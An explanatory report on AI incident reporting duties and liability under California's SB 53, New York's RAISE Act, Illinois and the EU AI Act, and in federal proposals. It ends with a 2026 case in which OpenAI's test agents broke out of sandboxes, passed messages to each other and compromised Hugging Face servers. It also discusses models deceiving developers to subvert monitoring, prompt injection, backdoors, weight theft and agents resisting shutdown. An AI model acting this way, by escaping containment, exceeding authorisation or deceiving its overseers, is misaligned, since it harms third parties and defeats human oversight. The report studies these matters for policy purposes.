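# Disclosure of high-risk AI incidents by major developers: definitions, reporting duties and liability

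## What disclosure duties and liability rules are, and whom they cover

Disclosure duties and liability rules are two legal responses to AI systems that cause, or nearly cause, damage outside the company that built them. A disclosure duty, also called a transparency duty, requires the developer to give information to an authority or the public. A liability rule requires the developer to pay compensation for harm it caused.

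In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions on a computer by itself to complete a task. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the case. The case raises two separate legal questions: whether OpenAI had to tell anyone in government, and whether it owes Hugging Face money.

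Whether a developer must report an incident is a separate question from whether it must pay for the harm. If an agent's intrusion costs its victim two million dollars in repairs and hurts nobody, the developer may well be liable but have no duty to report, because the US state laws on AI incidents mostly set their harm thresholds at physical injury or a billion dollars of damage. The same laws can require a report when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, even if an engineer catches it before anyone is harmed and there is nobody to compensate.

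### Who owes what to whom

A developer must report incidents to the state whether or not it was at fault. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is typical. Under the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Other disclosures are required even if no incident has occurred. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the largest developers must also publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk.

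A large developer that fails to make a required disclosure in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the Attorney General does not have to prove a loss. EU fines can be much higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million.

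A liability rule determines when a developer must compensate an injured person. The developer owes nothing until harm occurs, and the amount then depends largely on the size of the harm. Usually the claimant must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss, though for some activities the law does not require carelessness. Reporting an incident truthfully does not remove liability unless the legislature has created a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets a stated condition such as prompt reporting.

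The three American states that have legislated on catastrophic risk from advanced AI passed disclosure statutes and did not change the law of compensation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, denies any private right of action, meaning an injured person's right to sue under the statute. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same denial. All three laws also preserve rights and remedies under existing law. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not sue under the New York act over a developer's failure to file a report, but it could still sue over its losses if ordinary law gave it a claim.

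SB 53 sets no general standard of care. The legislature used the language of negligence law in the opening findings, where it declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But the closest requirement in the operative sections is that a large developer comply with its own published safety framework, so the company writes much of the standard against which the state may penalise it.

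### Which developers the laws cover

The three state laws cover only "frontier models", which they define as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many different tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take about four months to reach that threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

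A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains such a model or starts to train one. Coverage therefore begins with the training run, before any customer uses the model, and includes internal testing, when agents may misbehave.

A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a well-funded young laboratory can train a frontier model and still fall below this threshold. Only large frontier developers must publish risk-management frameworks, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Merken and Scarcella's description of the California law as one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue is therefore right for the publication duty but not for the reporting duty.

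In California, New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. How much this matters depends on how many companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations while earning less than $500 million a year. The number is presumably small, but it could grow as computing gets cheaper.

Geographic limits do little to narrow coverage, because few commercial developers will stay out of New York, California and Illinois all at once. New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but exempts academic research at accredited universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' statutes together amount to a de facto national standard.

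The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and lets providers contest the classification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching the most advanced models, and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. (The ten thousand chips would pass that threshold in under two weeks.) The provider, which is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model lacks such capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

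The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not remove it from the category. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review, so it may change.

A compute threshold lets a developer tell whether the law will apply before it spends the money. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and in doing so to consider whether developers could determine their status in advance and whether outsiders could check it. But compute measures only what went into a model, so a developer with better methods might build something equally dangerous with less compute and owe California no report.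 The legislature partly conceded this in its findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The EU's power to designate models handles that case better, but it leaves some developers less sure whether the rules cover them.

### What "high risk" means

In ordinary speech, a high-risk AI incident is one that causes or threatens grave harm, but the EU's AI Act defines a "high-risk AI system" by how the system is used. The two meanings overlap much less than readers might expect.

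European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, migration and policing.

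A fairly simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be a high-risk AI system, while a frontier model does not become one because its agents break into another company's servers. The relevant terms for such a break-in are "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in the American states, so a lawyer would read those definitions first. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own frontier model can have duties for both the high-risk system and the frontier model, but the two sets of duties remain separate.

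In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the obligations for high-risk systems but not the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Confusing the two therefore leads to mistakes about dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, including incident reporting, have applied since August 2025.

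### From SB 1047 to European enforcement

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that he then convened a working group to design a different policy. The group published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on that work. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The EU AI Act's duties on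 general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out from the vetoed SB 1047, including annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act would also have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement contains no such prohibition, so the RAISE Act, like SB 53, is mainly about frameworks and reports.

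### The case for starting with disclosure

The reasoning behind that choice is called "trust but verify", which goes back to the California report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with a group under Scott Singer, presents it as a response to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that legislating early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Frontier companies also hold much of the technical knowledge needed to write good rules. So the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and gives public bodies the means to check. What the state learns can then inform stricter law if needed.

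SB 53's findings give another reason to make disclosure compulsory. The major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature judged that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

Verification is the weak half of the formula, at least in California. SB 53 requires a developer to say how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit, and the Office of Emergency Services relies largely on what developers send it. Ziosi's group supports the law but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Since doing the work, one member of the group has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which is relevant when weighing the group's support.

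Under a liability rule, by contrast, a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out for itself which precautions work. The state does not need to know this in advance, and a court reviews the matter afterwards. This can work reasonably well where harms are frequent and traceable and the developer can pay. But the state laws concern events that might kill more than 50 people, and a legislature that first learns of such a danger through a lawsuit learns of it too late to prevent the harm.

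### The federal gap

No US federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour. Merken and Scarcella found none in mid-September 2026, and on 10 November Ziosi's group still described the federal government as grappling with "similar questions".

Older laws cover some AI incidents. Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. These laws may not apply when a model tries to escape its developer's control during a test, because the incident may not be material to investors, expose personal data or involve deception.

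Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill the gap. One bill would create a federal disclosure duty, requiring companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that developers are taking precautions, under a "duty of care" standard. That standard is closer to the idea behind negligence, although a regulator would apply it.

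Federal action could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Davis Polk notes that a December 2025 executive order raised the possibility of federal lawsuits against state AI laws deemed "onerous and excessive". Each of the three statutes also allows a developer to satisfy the incident-reporting duty by meeting a state-designated federal standard that is at least as strict. When Davis Polk reviewed New York's final text in 2026, there was no such federal standard to designate.

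## How the laws define a reportable incident

Any comparison of federal and state reporting standards starts with how each defines a reportable event, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

The definitions differ in the kinds of event they cover, such as theft of the model, misuse by a customer, or an agent acting on its own. They also differ in how much harm must follow, how close the link must be between the model and the harm, and whether danger counts if nobody gets hurt.

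Lawmakers disagree most about whether an event must cause harm to count as a reportable incident. Laws in California, New York and the EU mostly require harm, while US federal agencies and one bill in Congress do not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

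### California's four categories

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Two of the four categories of incident depend on another defined term, "catastrophic risk".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

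The statute excludes some risks from the definition. Information does not count if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk by doing so. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so an incident that cuts a company's market value by $2 billion but damages no property stays below the threshold. "Property" does include intangible property, so destroyed data could presumably count, though the statute gives no method for valuing it.

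The first category of critical safety incident concerns model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to strip out its safeguards. SB 53 covers accessing, changing or removing the weights without authorisation, but only if death or bodily injury results. A theft alone is therefore not reportable. The developer would have to learn that the theft had later led to an injury or death, which it probably could not observe directly.

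Loss of control of a frontier model is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute sets no minimum number of victims, so one person's broken arm would be enough. It does not define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "evading the control" of the developer or user. A lawyer might read the two phrases together, although the legislature chose different words. A developer would have no duty under this heading to report an agent that escapes its test environment and damages only computers, even if the repairs were expensive.

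A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It is the only category that property damage can trigger, but its wording leaves unclear how much harm must occur. For example, an autonomous cyberattack on a hospital network might kill three people when it could have killed hundreds. On a narrow reading, the risk has materialised only if the actual harm passes the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. On a broader reading, it has materialised if the risk was that large and caused some harm. The narrow reading seems more natural, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer it when deciding whether to report. The three deaths might still be reportable as a loss of control, if that is what happened.

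Deception of the developer is the only category that does not require harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so lying to a customer does not qualify, and the deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because laboratories run tests that try to get a model to cheat or hide things, and without this exception every successful test might require a report. Read literally, the exception does not cover a model that deceives its monitors during an ordinary coding test, since that test was not designed to elicit deception.

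The last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to apply. A model that falsifies a log to hide a skipped step has deceived its developer, but that hardly shows that mass casualties have become more likely. A model that disables monitoring and then tries to copy itself to an outside server comes much closer to meeting the condition. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the condition.

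The required causal link also varies between categories. For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, the event must result in or cause the injury. Catastrophic risk requires only that the developer's activities with the model "materially contribute" to the harm, so there can be other causes. If a terrorist follows a model's instructions for making a weapon, the terrorist's crime does not exclude the event from the definition.

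### How SB 53 came to require actual harm

The injury requirements were late additions to SB 53. On 11 September 2025, eighteen days before Newsom signed the bill, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how amendments had narrowed it since the committee first passed it. One change limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. These were presumably the categories for model weights and loss of control, since both now require an injury.

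The committee's stated reason for all the changes was "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. This opposition explains the changes politically, but it doesn't justify treating stolen weights as harmless until someone dies.

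The same negotiations produced some of the exclusions, including those for publicly available information, lost share value and lawful federal activity. The amendments also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

The committee's explanation of the bill still describes a broader definition than the one in the text. Its example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report urgently to law enforcement is the discovery that a model helped someone develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has used the weapon, the catastrophic risk has not yet caused harm, and the example fits none of the four categories unless deception or stolen weights were also involved. The legislature's findings likewise justify incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, yet most of the definition applies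 only after someone has been hurt.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, not only death or injury, and the model can be any foundation model, even one below the compute threshold. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, because it covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The law can therefore protect an employee whose work concerns events that the employer need not report.

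The two versions are easy to confuse. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise SB 53 for making developers wait for confirmed harm, and quote the whistleblower version as evidence. The version that governs developers' reports is even narrower, so their criticism applies more strongly to it.

### New York before and after its amendment

New York's final RAISE text uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and the same four categories. Events involving model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialised, and the threshold is again more than 50 people or $1 billion, as in Illinois. Deception of the developer requires no harm but counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, with the same exception for tests designed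 to elicit deception. A developer that has decided whether an event is reportable in California has therefore largely decided whether it is reportable in New York, although New York allows much less time to report.

The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead called the reportable event a "safety incident" and based it on "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting with little human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers had to report known cases of critical harm, as well as several kinds of event in which no such harm had occurred but which gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

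Those events included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested; the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights; the critical failure of a technical or administrative control; and unauthorised use of the model.

The 2025 text set a higher threshold than the final text, 100 people rather than 50, but the number mattered less because the harm did not have to happen. If someone stole the weights of a capable model, the 2025 text would probably have required the developer to report the theft as soon as it knew of it and could see the danger. Under the final text, the developer can wait until the harm occurs, which may never happen.

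The older definition also relied on a single phrase, about demonstrable evidence, to exclude trivial events. Without it, the definition could have covered the many small steps an agent takes that no user specifically requested, and "unauthorised use" could describe a customer who breaks the terms of service. Developers could have disagreed widely about what counted as demonstrable evidence.

### The EU's "serious incident"

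Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the definition, which sets no minimum financial loss. An intrusion that costs its victim $2 million and injures nobody might qualify as serious harm to property, depending on how regulators interpret "serious".

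The word "indirectly" in the European definition matters for companies that supply models to others. Suppose a software firm builds a medical assistant on a general-purpose model, the assistant recommends the wrong dose, a nurse follows the recommendation and the patient dies. The model's developer is two steps removed from the death, but its model is still one of the causes. The European wording covers causes several steps removed from the harm and does not state how much each step must contribute, while California's "materially contribute" requires a minimum contribution from the model.

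Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act includes infringements of fundamental rights obligations in its definition. A program that marks down job applicants because of their ethnic origin may break EU equality law without injuring anyone or damaging any property. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can use this part of the definition to decide when to report, because they would first have to list all the relevant obligations, work out what would infringe each one, and then find signs of infringement in the data they hold. They have a similar objection to "serious harm to a person's health", because the Act gives developers no measure of seriousness.

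SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to test, but Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users meets neither the 50-person nor the $1 billion threshold. As an intermediate design, they point to DORA, the EU's rules on computer incidents at financial firms. DORA uses several moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses.

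#### Applying a definition written for systems to models

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident in terms of an AI *system*, meaning a working product or service, but the developers of the most capable AI mostly owe their duties as providers of *models*. The same model may be a component of a chatbot, a hiring tool and a program that controls machinery, all built by different companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but it uses the same definition without adapting it to models.

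The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign as a way to show compliance, focuses on the model's role in an incident. The harm usually occurs through somebody else's system, and the provider then traces it back to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report the chain of events and the model's part in it. They must also monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers and users a clear way to report incidents to them. This makes sense for a company that can see what its model produced but not the harm that followed.

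The Code also goes beyond the four harms listed in Article 3(49) by setting a separate reporting period for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and cases where a model copies out its own weights. Because a voluntary code cannot amend the Act, it is unclear whether a breach that leads to none of the four harms legally counts as a serious incident or is just something that signatories have agreed to report. Even so, a signatory in Europe has more reason to report stolen weights than a developer in California does.

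The Code's list of risks to assess is also wider than California's. METR's *frontier ai regulations*, a January 2026 comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation among the Code's four risks, alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing equivalent to harmful manipulation. This difference affects what developers must look for more than what they must report, because an incident counts as serious under EU law only if it has one of the results listed in Article 3(49).

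The European Commission has offered less help to model providers than to providers of high-risk systems, who report under Article 73. In September 2025 it published draft guidance on that article for consultation. The draft interpreted the shared definition but excluded general-purpose models with systemic risk, because their duty comes from Article 55. A regulator dealing with a model may still find its readings of terms such as "indirectly" persuasive. But the draft does not settle how far a model's provider must trace an injury through other companies' products, and unless a final text does, the provider has mainly the Code for guidance.

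### Definitions that count danger itself

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance whose definition of an incident does not require harm. The guidance covers AI agents in training and evaluation, and uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

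According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant action without instruction and thereby compromise either the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the operator's arrangements for human oversight. Outside computer security, examples include an agent contacting outsiders without permission, making an unauthorised payment or operating physical equipment improperly. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

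Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the developer. The agent also doesn't have to deceive anyone or make a catastrophe more likely, so many events that fail SB 53's deception test would still be control incidents. The main limit on the definition is the word "significant", which the operator has a good deal of room to interpret.

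The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows it as an instruction. The guidance treats the resulting action as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it. It does the same with a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately altered to behave differently when it receives a hidden signal.

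The agencies were trying to distinguish agents that depart from their task on their own from agents that attackers hijack. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data. NIST's May 2026 slides, *ai incident response sketching problem space*, had drawn a similar distinction, putting attacks on AI in one category and harm from its misuse or malfunction in another. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering covering the two in separate parts of its main guidance.

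Separating prompt injections from unprompted breakouts helps in choosing a remedy. A prompt injection calls for better defences against outsiders, while an agent that breaks out unprompted may need different training or tighter containment. Combining the two would also make it harder to tell from the reports whether agents were becoming less controllable or attackers were becoming more active.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A company whose files are deleted by an agent suffers the same loss whether or not planted text caused the deletion. The article is right about the victim but overstates what would go unreported, since a hijacked agent may still be a cybersecurity incident under other rules. A harder problem is that a developer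 may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. An agent might also send a file in response to a planted instruction and then erase the logs without being instructed to.

The federal definition of a control incident would probably not qualify as a substitute for SB 53's definition, because it excludes harmful acts that a human directs. It is stricter than SB 53's on agents that act by themselves, but it doesn't cover a person who steals model weights or a user who gets a model's help in making a weapon.

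Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover more of these cases. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates its introduction to 25 June 2026. The announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the reportable incidents:

- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
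- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

The announcement doesn't require injury or damage for any of them, so the theft of model weights would be reportable even if it led to no harm. The bill would also treat some capabilities as incidents, so a developer could have to report a test result even if the model had not misbehaved. That is closer to the "dangerous capabilities" idea that California dropped as a separate definition. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough for the duty to apply.

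The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, though its definitions create no reporting duty. An AI *incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI *hazard* is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The harms covered resemble those in the EU Act but are broader, and include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. A theft of model weights that has harmed nobody would be a hazard.

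### Where the threshold should lie

| Definition | What kind of event | Harm required | Link to the model | Does danger alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act: weights | Unauthorised access, alteration or removal | Death or bodily injury | Event results in the injury | No |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act: catastrophic harm | Weapons assistance, autonomous attack or crime, evasion of control | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, on the narrow reading | Material contribution | No |
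| SB 53 and final RAISE Act: loss of control | Loss of control, undefined | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control causes the injury | No |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act: deception | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Model's own conduct | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, failed controls, unauthorised use | None for these events | Event involves the model | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk |
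| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Direct or indirect | No |
| Federal control incident | Significant uninstructed action by an agent | None | Agent is the source | Yes |
| Federal control near miss | Event that nearly became a control incident | None | Agent is the source | Yes |
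| Moran bill | Evasion of oversight, weights theft, dangerous capabilities | None listed | Model's conduct, capability or security | Yes |
| OECD incident | Development, use or malfunction of AI | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Direct or indirect | No |
| OECD hazard | Development, use or malfunction of AI | None | Could plausibly lead to an incident | Yes |

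The argument for a high threshold is that it produces a small number of reports that officials can use. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a frontier developer submits. If each report involves an injury, the office has a clear reason to act. If developers must also report every agent that crosses a boundary, a serious warning could sit unread among hundreds of minor ones. The federal guidance tells operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

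Injuries are also easier to verify than risks. Two laboratories can disagree about whether the same behaviour increased the danger of a catastrophe, so the number of incidents each one reports may depend more on how cautious its lawyers are than on how its models behave. A laboratory with good monitoring would also find more near misses, and could look worse than one that did not monitor for them.

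Evidence on the number of incidents is thin. The Mitiga executive writing for TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at above 80. A government office could read 80 reports in four months. But these are the cases that companies noticed and chose to publish, or that others documented. A legal duty that covered near misses would presumably produce many more.

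A low threshold, on the other hand, warns the government while it can still act. An incident that kills more than 50 people would probably reach the news even if no law required developers to report it. Hoefer adds that near misses can reveal recurring weaknesses, whereas an accident identifies something that failed once. He cites a recommendation from GovAI, a research organisation, that reporting regimes should cover near misses for AI too.

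Gomez and colleagues argue for a narrower duty to report urgently before harm occurs. It would apply when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and its result. Stolen model weights fit these conditions well, because someone other than the developer who saw the theft will see the injury. Gomez and colleagues cite as precedent the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox at once.

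To see how such rules might work, the researchers applied their own eight-part framework to ten incidents and variations on them. The framework was designed to decide when an incident needs an international response, so its threshold differs from that of a domestic reporting law. They escalated five of the incidents, marked two for a lower-level alert and discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot that they had themselves classed as a near miss. This was a paper exercise run by the framework's designers, and it cannot show how many useful warnings a real law would produce. But it suggests that adding near misses to a definition will not by itself catch every important one.

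Some harms escape any threshold that applies only to single events. The same researchers cite an estimate that the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of a deepfake scandal. Each image might count as a moderate harm and the total as a severe one, but SB 53 has no provision for adding them together, whereas DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents that share a cause. The researchers also describe "standing conditions", such as psychological harm spread across a very large number of users, which have no clear beginning and no single incident to report. They suggest tracking the rate of such harm and issuing an alert when it changes abnormally.

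Choosing between a high and a low threshold is easier for some events than for others. Confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights ought to be rare, and a developer can establish it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Requiring a report even when nobody has been injured would give officials an early warning with little extra paperwork, so the case for California's present rule, which requires an injury, looks weak here. The choice is harder for boundary-crossing by agents, which may be common and mostly minor. For these events, it would be better for developers to report regular totals of near misses, with individual reports for the worst, than to file a separate report every time.

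SB 53 has no built-in process for making either change. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to amend the definition.

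## The incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

About six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in has the fullest public record of any incident in 2026. It was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since the agents left their test environment and attacked an outside company without instructions from anyone, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

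### The July intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models worked as agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that could fetch software packages through an internal service but were not supposed to reach the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that agents working on those tasks caused most of the trouble. The agents used the package service to leave each other messages, found a way through it to the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

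According to the technical report that OpenAI published the same day, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. It was covering the findings of METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that OpenAI gave access.

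OpenAI's accounts give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet despite restrictions | Around this time an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd activity in the research network | Responders trace it to a cyber test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
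| 4–5 July | Agent activity brings down the package service | Responders find that agents had administrator-level control, and take the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume; agents regain internet access | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
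| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood publish theirs | |

Hugging Face had detected the attack, contained it and told the public before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The companies linked the agents to the attack when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

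Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May.

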